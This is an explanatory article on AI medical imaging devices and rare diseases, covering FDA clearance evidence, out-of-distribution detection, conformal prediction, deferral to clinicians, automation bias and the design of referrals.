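Most AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA clears the device if it accepts this comparison for the device's intended use. Clearance doesn't establish that patients do better with the device, that it works equally well at every hospital, or that it detects every rare form of the disease.

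In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (August 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues reviewed all the AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to registered prospective trials, although their own breakdown classes four of those trials as retrospective. Twelve devices had posted trial results, and three had trials whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the linked trials. Only nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup, most often by sex or age.

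*FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) points out that this does not show the other devices are unsafe or ineffective. The review relied on public records and did not systematically look for unregistered studies, so it probably missed some evidence. Many manufacturers also test accuracy on stored images, which can be a reasonable way to measure sensitivity.

Those accuracy tests are often small, though. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Fewer than half had a reported sample size, and the median among those was 300 patients. If half of those 300 patients had the disease, and 3% of that half had a rare form, the test would include only four or five rare cases. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of devices had no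 reported clinical test and relied on their similarity to an earlier device. A hospital that wants to use a cleared device should therefore ask the manufacturer for the device's results on each important rare type, including the number of cases.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want regulators to require outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after a device is cleared. Such trials could show whether the device helps patients on average. But a 2,000-patient trial would have only an 18% chance of including even one patient with a condition that affects one in 10,000, so it could not replace enriched test sets.

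## Making the system recognise cases it should not judge

For most kinds of rare case, nobody can collect enough examples to show that a system is safe. The alternative is for the system to abstain, which requires identifying those cases before its answer takes effect. Developers can use three layers of checks: eligibility rules based on the patient's record and the equipment, image-quality checks, and scores that estimate how unfamiliar an image is to the network.

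### Eligibility rules and image-quality checks

An eligibility rule excludes patients or images using facts known before the network runs, such as the patient's age, previous surgery or the model of camera. Such rules are reliable because they do not depend on the network, but they cover only problems that somebody anticipated and that the record mentions. A rule excluding patients with previous brain surgery would stop the scans with staples, but it would not exclude a patient with an old, dark bleed and no surgical history.

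Image-quality checks deal with images that are blurred, dark or of the wrong kind. Photographs of the outside of the eye, and even chest X-rays, can end up in software meant for retinal photographs, according to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) built a check for X-rays taken from the side, which a system trained on frontal views should not judge. They trained an image generator (a generative adversarial network) on frontal X-rays. For each new X-ray, their program searches for the closest image the generator can make and runs a statistical test on the difference. The check was right 97.5% of the time at its best setting and 82.5% at its worst, compared with 83% for a simple edge-detection method, so the choice of setting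 mattered as much as the choice of method.

A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar disease, taken with the right camera, passes both layers. Only a score for unfamiliar inputs could stop it.

### How the scores work

The simplest score is the top probability, the highest probability the network gives to any label. If it falls below a threshold, the system refers the image. Its weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the same top probability, 87%, as logits of 0, −2 and −4, although every label has much weaker support in the second case.

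The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

energy = −ln( Σ_k e^(f_k(x)) )

As before, f_k(x) is the logit for label k. The energy is about −4.1 for the first set of logits and −0.1 for the second. Higher energy suggests a less familiar image.

Other scores use the network's features, the list of numbers it has computed for an image just before the last layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these lie from the nearest label's average:

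distance = min over labels y of (z − μ_y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_y)

Here z is the image's features, μ_y is their average for training images with label y, and Σ describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, the formula gives the number of standard deviations between the image and the average, squared. If the feature averages 10 for a label and has a standard deviation of 2, an image with a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and scores 9. A nearest-neighbour score instead measures the distance to, say, the fifth-closest training image.

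Developers can also check whether answers differ between several networks trained from different random starting points, or between repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off each time. Disagreement suggests that the training images were not enough to determine the answer. But networks trained on the same images can also agree on the same mistake.

### Results on medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* tested 24 detection methods on 14 datasets, grouped around three tasks: recognising dividing cells in tissue, recognising instruments in videos of surgery, and telling Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain MRI. The table covers the hardest realistic inputs, such as cells from another cancer, instruments from another operation and brains with strokes or tumours. The first four columns show how often a method ranked an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one, where guessing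 would score 50%. The last column shows the average share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Score | Cells | Instruments | Brain MRI | Average | Unfamiliar images let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 12% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% | 51% |
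| Nearest neighbour | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% | 63% |
| Top probability | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 92% |
| Disagreement (parts switched off) | 55.8% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 53.0% | 92% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 92% |

Top probability did little better than guessing because the network was often more confident on unfamiliar images. When it labelled a familiar image "grasper", its average probability was 79%. When it gave that label to images of robotic surgery on pigs, with instruments absent from its training data, the average was 94%.

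The 96% in the top row overstates how well that method would detect unlabelled diseases. The method needs examples of unfamiliar images to set the weight of each layer, and it is especially good at detecting a change of scanner or staining. Its performance fell sharply on cells of a different type that came from the same hospital and scanner as the training images. Images from a patient with an unlabelled disease usually come from a familiar scanner too.

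In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) tested such cases. They trained networks on retinal photographs, skin lesions and bowel tissue, with 50 times as many images of the most common category as of the rarest, and held back some categories from training. One of these was a blocked central retinal artery, an emergency. Their own method combines three classifiers, each tuned to a different part of the range from common to rare, with a fourth that only separates familiar from unfamiliar images. The table shows how many unfamiliar images it caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar ones.

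| Unfamiliar input | Retina | Skin | Bowel tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories absent from training | 9% | 5% | 16% |
| Artificially damaged images | 86% | 84% | 77% |
| Everyday photographs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The method matched or beat the five others tested on absent categories, but on skin lesions it caught no more of them than random flagging would have. Its perfect scores on everyday photographs are less impressive than they look because the training included other everyday photographs as examples to reject. These detectors can serve as quality checks, but they are far from good enough to be the only protection against an unlabelled disease.

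### Why rare and unknown diseases look alike

Anudeep and Sundaresan explain that a network with few examples of a disease learns a poor representation of it. The features it extracts from images of that disease are scattered and close to the boundaries between labels. The top probability is then low, and the distance from an image's features to the label's average is unreliable because that average comes from only a handful of images. An unknown disease can produce the same low probability and odd features, so a threshold strict enough to flag it will also flag many known but rare diseases.

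Failing to flag an unknown disease is worse than flagging a rare known one. Flagging the known disease leads to a referral, and the system was likely to misjudge that image anyway. When the system labels an unknown disease as a known one, or as healthy, it gives a wrong answer without any warning.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is more basic than a shortage of examples, because training rewards a network only for learning features that distinguish its labels from one another. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as stranger than an image of something it was trained on only 54% of the time, because the features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks fit dogs too. A network trained to find diabetic bleeding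 could overlook a mole at the back of the eye for the same reason. Similarly, in *OpenMIBOOD*, a network trained to recognise instruments barely responded to smoke elsewhere in the picture.

Li and colleagues tested whether better thresholds or distance measures could help by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with training on both kinds, the classifier could not fully separate them in the harder sets. Low confidence has a different flaw as a sign that an image is unfamiliar, because it can also result from a familiar image that is ambiguous, and it can miss a strange image that looks clear-cut. Larger models, groups of models and training on sample outliers did not remove these problems.

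They call the whole approach "fundamentally flawed", which seems too strong a claim to apply to every kind of medical data. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that identify tumours from chemical marks on their DNA. They collected 33 clinical samples that a deployed classifier had misjudged, all of tumour types absent from training. Their best score, based on whether a sample's features point in the direction typical of any known tumour type, ranked such a sample as more unusual than one of a known type 97.6% of the time. Their networks had to distinguish 65 or 91 tumour types, so they probably learned a wider range of features than a network with three labels. Still, 33 samples are few, and the results depended heavily on the choice of score. With sarcomas as the known tumours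 and brain tumours as the unknown ones, a nearest-neighbour score reached 97.4% and the Mahalanobis distance 60.7%.

Theoretical results are similarly mixed. If an unknown disease can produce exactly the same image as a known one, no detector can tell them apart. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several theorems showing that detection cannot be learned in some settings, but also finds that their conditions may not hold in practice and works out when learning is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection becomes learnable in several cases previously ruled out if learning is defined less strictly. The strict definition requires one number of training examples to be enough for every version of the problem, while the weaker one lets the number depend on the version.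 A hospital doesn't know which version it faces, so under the weaker definition it cannot tell when it has enough examples.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Because these scores come without guarantees, some researchers turn to conformal prediction, which replaces the single answer with a set of labels that probably contains the right one. The developer takes labelled images that the network did not train on, called the calibration set, and calculates for each:

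s = 1 − (the probability the network gave to the correct label)

With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest value of s. If that value is 0.8, then for each new patient the system lists every label to which it assigns a probability of at least 20%.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, the new value of s is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places when ranked among theirs. It falls in the first 90 places 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the set includes the correct label. The guarantee holds however poor the network is, though a poor network will produce large sets.

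But the 90% is an average over all patients. In the imaginary screening service, the sets could omit the right answer for all 1,000 unusual scans and still meet the target if they included it for 91% of the ordinary ones. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) found that sets for seven types of skin lesion met the overall target, but included the right label more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for every other type, including melanoma. In *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026), which used chemical compounds instead of images, the target was 90%, but the sets included the right label for only 38.9% of the rarer class in one dataset and 4.2% in another.

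The standard remedy is to calibrate each label separately, so that the guarantee holds for each label and not just on average. With separate thresholds, the 4.2% rose to 94.6%. The price is data. For a label with n calibration images and an allowed failure rate of α, the threshold is the value of s at this rank:

rank = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

This rank cannot be larger than n, which sets a minimum number of images.

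| Target for each label | Calibration images needed per label | Years needed at five cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | About 2 |
| 99% | 99 | About 20 |
| 99.9% | 999 | About 200 |

With fewer images, the threshold becomes infinite, so every patient's set includes the label. A service with 200 such labels would give every patient a set of at least 200 possible diagnoses.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, describe this as a choice between small sets that leave out rare classes and enormous ones that include them, and offer methods in between. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, use the network's weights to predict a threshold for classes with no calibration images. On everyday photographs, this raised the inclusion rate for the class with the lowest rate by 5.8 percentage points, but it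 made no difference on a collection of plant and animal pictures with an extreme tail. They also found that fewer than about 35 test images per class were too few to demonstrate any improvement, even for a method given the correct answers. A hospital that sees five cases a year would therefore need about seven years to find out whether such a correction worked.

Even a perfectly calibrated system cannot include a disease in its prediction set if it has no label for that disease. The guarantee also no longer holds when the patients or scanners change. Mehrtens and colleagues saw it fail on tissue slides from other hospitals, and restored it by recalibrating on 1,000 new images.

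They also warn against letting the system judge every case whose set contains only one label and refer the rest. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the set must contain the correct one for 90% of patients. One system could give 80% of patients the correct single label, 10% a wrong single label and 10% both labels. Another could give 90% of patients both labels and 10% a wrong single label. Both meet the target, but every case the second system judges on its own is judged wrongly.

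### A limit on what confidence can do

Selective prediction is a more direct approach. The system judges only the share of cases it is most confident about, called its coverage, and refers the rest. The developer then measures accuracy on the cases it judged. How well confidence identifies errors can change with the data. Prabhu and colleagues found that their report-writing models did better at this than a contrastive model on three public collections of chest X-rays, but worse on the company's own images.

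However good the confidence score is, the accuracy of the underlying answers limits what it can achieve, as Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, show for rare diseases. Suppose a system is right on a share p of N cases and judges a share c of them. It judges cN cases, and the number it gets right among them cannot exceed cN, nor can it exceed pN, the number of right answers that exist. Dividing by cN gives:

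accuracy on judged cases ≤ min(1, p/c)

If a model is right about 46 of 1,000 patients, its base accuracy is 4.6%. If it answers for only 100 of them, its accuracy is at most 46%, which it reaches when all 46 right answers are among the 100. Recalibration can't raise that limit, because confidence scores only rank the model's answers without correcting any of them.

Jiang and colleagues applied the bound to 2,000 patient records, each pairing a list of findings, such as seizures or short stature, with a confirmed diagnosis. Of the patients, 939 had an ultra-rare disease, one that affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000. The systems had to rank possible diagnoses. Most were language models, but one was Exomiser, a tool clinicians already use, and another was the researchers' own program, which matches a patient's findings to published profiles of 8,553 diseases.

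| System | First answer right, less rare diseases | First answer right, ultra-rare diseases | Ceiling when answering 10% of ultra-rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% | 7–46% |
| Five medical models | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% | 36–76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.2% | 18.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% | 100% |
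| Exomiser, findings only | 21.2% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Profile matching | 31.4% | 25.6% | 100% |

None of the small models and only two of the five medical models could reach even 50% accuracy on a tenth of the ultra-rare cases. For the large models, the bound doesn't rule out any level of accuracy. When their ultra-rare answers were ranked by stated confidence, the top 10% were right roughly 69–79% of the time, with ties broken as favourably as possible. That is a big improvement on their 15.8–22.4% accuracy across all ultra-rare cases, but at least one in five of these confident answers was still wrong. All the large models came from DeepSeek, so the figures do not show what the strongest models can do.

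The benefit of reasoning is also smaller than it looks. With reasoning switched on, the model returned answers for only 849 of the 939 patients. Among the patients for whom both versions returned answers, the gain was 1.9 percentage points.

### Is the top answer right, or is any candidate right?

The "two decisions" in the title are whether to trust the system's first answer and whether the right answer is among its candidates at all. Developers often use the top score for both. Jiang and colleagues split the score of a disease d for a patient x into two parts:

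s(d | x) = b(x) + r(d | x)

Each disease's score is the sum of b(x), which is the same for every disease, and r(d | x), which is specific to that disease. A patient with many recorded findings may match every disease profile better than a patient with few, which raises b(x). Suppose one patient's two best candidates score 9.0 and 8.9, and another's score 5.0 and 2.0. The top score makes the first patient's diagnosis look more reliable, although the system can barely separate the two candidates. The gap between the top two scores favours the second patient's diagnosis, at 3.0 against 0.1, because subtraction cancels b(x).

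The gap was a far better guide than the top score to whether the first answer was right. The profile-matching program's first answer was correct in 81.0% of the ultra-rare cases with the largest 10% of gaps, compared with 45.8% of those with the highest 10% of top scores. For Exomiser, the figures were 29.0% and at most 4.3%. The 81.0% may be much too high, though, because many patient records and disease profiles drew on the same publications. Under the strictest correction for this overlap, the program's base accuracy fell from 25.6% to 5.2%, and its accuracy on the most confident 10% of cases fell to 12.3%.

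The gap between the top two candidates can be a poor guide to whether any candidate is right. If a patient's disease is missing from the list, every candidate may fit badly, but the gap will still be large if one fits much less badly than the next. The rare-disease records always had the right diagnosis on the list, so the researchers tested this on a search for research abstracts relevant to scientific claims. They removed some abstracts so that certain claims had no relevant ones left. Of the three signals compared, the gap was the best guide to whether the first result was relevant but the worst guide to whether any relevant abstract remained. A medical system needs a separate check for a missing disease, based on how well the candidates fit overall, which comparing them with each other can't reveal.

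A hospital also cannot choose between the signals from a system's scores alone. Jiang and colleagues prove that two systems can produce identical scores and have the same accuracy, yet the gap helps in one and hurts in the other. Choosing between the signals requires labelled cases, which are scarce for rare diseases. Certifying 80% accuracy on the most confident tenth of cases would take about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases. The system also tends to make the same errors on patients with the same disease, so the effective sample is smaller still. When the researchers tested thresholds on diseases missing from the calibration data, the error rate exceeded its promised limit in 11–44% of trials.

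The bound is looser if a list of five diagnoses counts as a success whenever it includes the right one, and four of the eight small models could in principle reach 50% accuracy on a tenth of the cases. Selecting cases by confidence can also be unfair to some patients. None of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings qualified as a confident case, although the profile-matching program was nearly as accurate for them (19.4%) as for patients with eight to eleven findings (24.0%).

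### Referrals in the screening service

The bound is less strict for the imaginary screening service, whose system is right on 70% of unusual scans. To be right on 99% of the unusual scans it judges, the system could judge at most 71% of them (0.70 / 0.99). It would have to refer at least 29%, even with a perfect confidence score.

Suppose the service adds a detector that flags 80% of its 1,000 unusual scans a year and 5% of its 99,000 ordinary ones. Clinicians would then receive 800 + 4,950 = 5,750 referrals a year, 86% of them ordinary scans. The system would still judge the other 200 unusual scans. If clinicians judge every referred scan correctly, how many of the system's 300 errors on unusual scans remain depends on which unusual scans the detector flags.

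| Where the 800 flags fall | Errors referred | Errors remaining | Error rate on the 200 unusual scans still judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the system's errors first | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Independently of errors | 240 | 60 | 30% |
| On correctly judged scans first | 100 | 200 | 100% |

If the flags are independent of errors, the system's accuracy on the unusual scans it keeps stays the same, and it makes fewer errors only because it judges fewer scans. In the last row, the detector flags all 700 scans that the system would have got right and only 100 that it would have got wrong.

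That row is an extreme case, but errors can partly follow the same pattern. A detector finds images that produce an unusual response in the network, and some missed findings, such as old bleeds, may not produce one. The detector may also flag a scan with an obvious artefact that the system would have read correctly.

Catching 80% of unusual scans is also optimistic. When the MARVEL detector flagged 5% of familiar images, it caught only 5–16% of images from categories absent from training. At that rate, if the detector were equally likely to flag the system's errors and its correct judgements, about 250 to 285 of the 300 errors would remain. A developer should therefore report both the share of rare cases the detector flags and the share of the system's errors on those cases that it flags.

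## Passing difficult cases to a clinician

The error counts for the imaginary screening service hold only if clinicians judge every referred scan correctly. If the detector's flags are independent of the system's errors, 60 of the 300 errors on unusual scans remain. But if clinicians misjudged 10% of the 800 unusual scans they received, they would add 80 errors, for a total of 140. If they misjudged 30%, as the system does, referral would not reduce the number of errors.

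### Dividing the work

Clinicians and a system can share the reading in three main ways.

| Arrangement | Scans clinicians read a year in the example | System misses they could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians read everything, with AI prompts | 100,000 | Any |
| Clinicians read only what the system refers | 5,750 | Only those among the referrals |
| Clinicians read the referrals and give a second read to what the system clears | 100,000 | Any |

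Software that provides prompts marks suspicious areas and leaves the judgement to the clinician. If it instead provides a second read, it makes its own judgement, so the hospital needs a rule for disagreements. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared AI with one emergency doctor on chest X-rays. Counting a finding if either reported it gave a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Counting it only if both did gave a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 99.5%. The first rule is clearly better for conditions that kill quickly. But the study combined separate readings statistically, so it does not show how the doctor would have reacted to the AI's answer.

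The best trials come from breast screening. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, so software can take over some of the work without leaving any image unread. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists prompts, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review (Sánchez, 2026), reports the results for about 106,000 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. In the imaginary service, one read for every scan and a second for every referral would take 105,750 reads, compared with 200,000 for double reading.

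*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial of 31,301 women in which AI triaged the mammograms. No radiologist read the low-risk ones, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every woman also had a standard double reading for comparison. The AI strategy cut the workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, which did not meet the trial's non-inferiority criterion. At that detection rate, the strategy found about 230 cancers, so a type that makes up 1% of them would have appeared about twice. The trial therefore supports referral for breast cancer as a whole but provides little evidence about its rare forms.

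Software can also check clinicians' decisions. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers re-examined mammograms that human readers had cleared but AI had flagged. This extra review can catch cancers the first readers missed, but it adds work.

### Learning to defer

The abstention scores described earlier depend only on the system and the image. But a referral improves accuracy only if the clinician is more likely than the system to be right. Learning to defer therefore trains a system on the clinician's errors as well as its own. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard loss, which is averaged over all cases:

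loss = (1 − r) × [system wrong] + r × [clinician wrong]

Here r is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The best rule is to defer when the clinician is at least as likely as the system to be right about that image. If the system has a 60% chance of being right, it should defer to a clinician with an 80% chance but not to one with a 50% chance. To train such a rule, a developer can add "defer" as an extra label and reward a high score for it whenever the clinician judged the image correctly.

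*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* shows why passing cases to a clinician might help. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, while the model was better at detecting early scarring of the liver. A system that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74–92%. An earlier system, CoDoC, reduced false positives by 25% on British mammograms without missing more cancers, according to *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023). Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, described the medical settings as hypothetical.

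Most research on learning to defer has used simulated clinicians. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI help. It also tested a version in which the system can also defer while showing the radiologist its answer.

| Who judges the X-rays | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
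| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI help | 92.3% |
| Standard learning to defer | 92.0% |
| Learning to defer, with AI help as an option | 97.5% |

The best version deferred 38.2% of cases, but it did just as well when given only the name of the finding. Adding the image reduced its accuracy to 94.4%. It had probably learned which reader was better at each finding rather than which X-rays were difficult. A hospital could do much the same with a printed list of the better reader for each finding, but the list would not help with an unusual presentation or a disease that has no label. The test was also small, and the researchers had to pool the radiologists' answers because different radiologists had read different images.

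Rare cases are a problem for learning to defer in general, because the developer needs clinicians' readings of many cases of each kind, along with the correct diagnoses. The standard loss also gives every error equal weight, so common cases dominate it, as they do in ordinary training.

Clinicians' performance also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They built a referral method that accounts for whether the clinician's recent answers were right, and it outperformed the standard method in tests with simulated experts. Such a system keeps more cases when the clinician seems tired. This makes sense for ordinary scans, but an image the system does not recognise should go to a rested colleague if the patient can safely wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points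 out that when experts are scarce, whether a referral is worthwhile also depends on how busy they are.

### Whether clinicians catch the system's misses

Computer-aided mammography was an early large-scale test of clinicians working with software. According to Works in Progress, the FDA approved it in 1998 and Medicare began paying extra for it in 2001. By 2010, radiologists used it for about 74% of American mammograms. Early trials had been promising, but in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

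An experiment from the same period suggests one reason for the disappointment. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 British readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with the software's prompts. Thirty of the sets showed cancer, and the researchers had chosen cases so that the software failed on 20 of those. The readers did so badly that the researchers asked 19 others to read the same films without prompts.

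| Cancers | Found by readers with prompts | Found by readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that the software marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 that it marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 on films with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Readers may have searched unmarked films less carefully, or dismissed something suspicious because the software had not marked it. Some of this trust was reasonable. The software placed about two marks on a typical case, so a film with no marks was more likely than usual to be normal.

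The harm is probably smaller in ordinary practice than in the experiment. The researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups, and the software missed far more cancers than readers expected. In the larger trial that preceded it, prompts did not significantly change average sensitivity or specificity. But the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers in that trial, so an average could easily hide an effect on how readers judged those cases. Later work also supports the idea that readers search less carefully when they have prompts. Health Imaging's *Missing the mark* describes a study in which people explored images less completely when software marked possible targets.

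Better software has not removed the problem. In one mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, incorrect AI suggestions reduced the accuracy of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. In a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases where they had classified the breast image correctly.

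Clinicians do not always defer to software, though. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers whose first reader was an AI with those whose first reader was a human. When the first read was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

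Clinicians can also be too sceptical of AI. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested AI as a replacement for the second reader, using past mammograms from 45,602 British women. The pairs of readers who arbitrated overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only after that screening round. The readers often had good reason for doubt, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location. Replacing the second reader halved the number of initial reads but increased arbitrations by 53%.

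Explanations and warnings may help less than a change in procedure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for an AI's answer does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty AI, but the participants were 175 students diagnosing an invented disease. In the 2004 experiment, the instructions already told readers to examine the films before looking at the prompts. It would be safer to hide the system's answer until the clinician has recorded a judgement.

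### Attention, workload and loss of skill

People can miss even obvious things they do not expect. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. This is not quite the same as missing a disease that readers know to be rare. A 1996 study cited by Alberdi and colleagues gives more direct evidence. It found that radiologists' judgements about lung disease depended on how common the disease was among the cases they saw. A reader who rarely sees a disease may therefore need stronger signs before reporting it.

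Referral could help with this. In the imaginary service, one scan in 100 is unusual, compared with about one in seven referrals (800 of 5,750). Clinicians would know that any referral could well be unusual. Each of the 200 unusual kinds would still be very rare, with about four referrals a year.

The other six in seven referrals are false alarms from the detector, and they could gradually make clinicians less attentive. If the flags are independent of the system's errors, the system's own answer would be wrong on about 240 of the unusual referrals and 25 of the ordinary ones, for a total of 265 out of 5,750. A clinician who could see these answers would find them right about 95% of the time and might start to approve them without much thought.

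Referred scans may also take longer to read. If an ordinary scan takes two minutes and an unusual one takes ten, reading every scan would take about 3,470 hours a year, and reading only the referrals would take about 300. Clinicians would read 94% fewer scans, but their reading time would fall by slightly less, 91%. If they had to examine every referral as thoroughly as an unusual scan, the referrals would take about 960 hours.

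Clinicians might also lose skills they no longer practise. In a 2025 study of colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign rather than proof, because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison. Different patients or heavier workloads could also have caused the decline, and the study does not establish how long any loss of skill lasts. In a separate randomised trial, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was in use. Any loss of skill would matter most when the software is unavailable or misses something.

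In the imaginary service, clinicians could keep some practice by reading a random 5% of the scans the system clears, without seeing its answers. This would add about 4,700 reads a year, nearly doubling their workload, but it could also reveal misses that the detector did not flag.

### What a referral must carry

A referral helps only if someone reads it and can tell why it was sent. It should contain at least four things, which the table illustrates with a head scan with surgical staples.

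| Item | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The full scan, earlier scans and the surgical history | The clinician cannot tell old changes from new ones |
| Reason for abstaining | "Unfamiliar bright material" | The clinician may check only for the disease the system was built to find |
| Time limit | Within the hour, because the patient could be bleeding | An urgent scan waits behind routine ones |
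| Named recipient | The radiologist on duty, with a named deputy | Everyone assumes that someone else has read it |

In the study by Warren and colleagues, readers said that previous mammograms had changed their decision in 60% of the AI-arm arbitrations where these were available.

A tool should report why it abstained so that the clinician knows what to do next. If the image is blurred, someone should take another photograph, but if it is unlike the tool's training images, a clinician should read it in full. In Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, the radiologist Nina Kottler argues that doctors need to know when a tool is likely to fail, such as when the patient moved in the scanner. The reason should not include a suggested diagnosis, since that could bias the clinician.

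The time limit should reflect the most dangerous plausible explanation, even if a harmless one is more likely. If the clinician hasn't replied when the limit passes, the software should alert the deputy and must never treat a missing reply as clearance. The hospital also needs to compare the expected number of referrals with its clinicians' available hours to check that they can meet the limit.

### Learning from clinicians' corrections

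Developers could use clinicians' corrections to improve a system. In a September proposal, *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, Zhu (2026) describes a way to do this for software that outlines organs and tumours on scans. For each scan, the system would accept its own outline, request a small correction from the clinician or hand over the whole case. It should request a correction only if a small one could produce an acceptable outline. For example, one click might remove a patch of bone that the software had included in a tumour, but if the software could not produce a usable outline at all, it should hand over the case.

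Zhu argues that such a system should learn to recognise kinds of error rather than rare diseases. A hospital may see a particular rare presentation only once or twice in its history, too few examples to learn from, but the same kinds of error occur across many diseases. For example, an outline may extend into a bright structure next to the target, break a thin structure into pieces or include an artefact.

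The imaginary service's system makes only about 1.5 errors a year on each unusual kind of scan, but if all 300 errors fell into ten kinds of mistake, there would be 30 examples of each.

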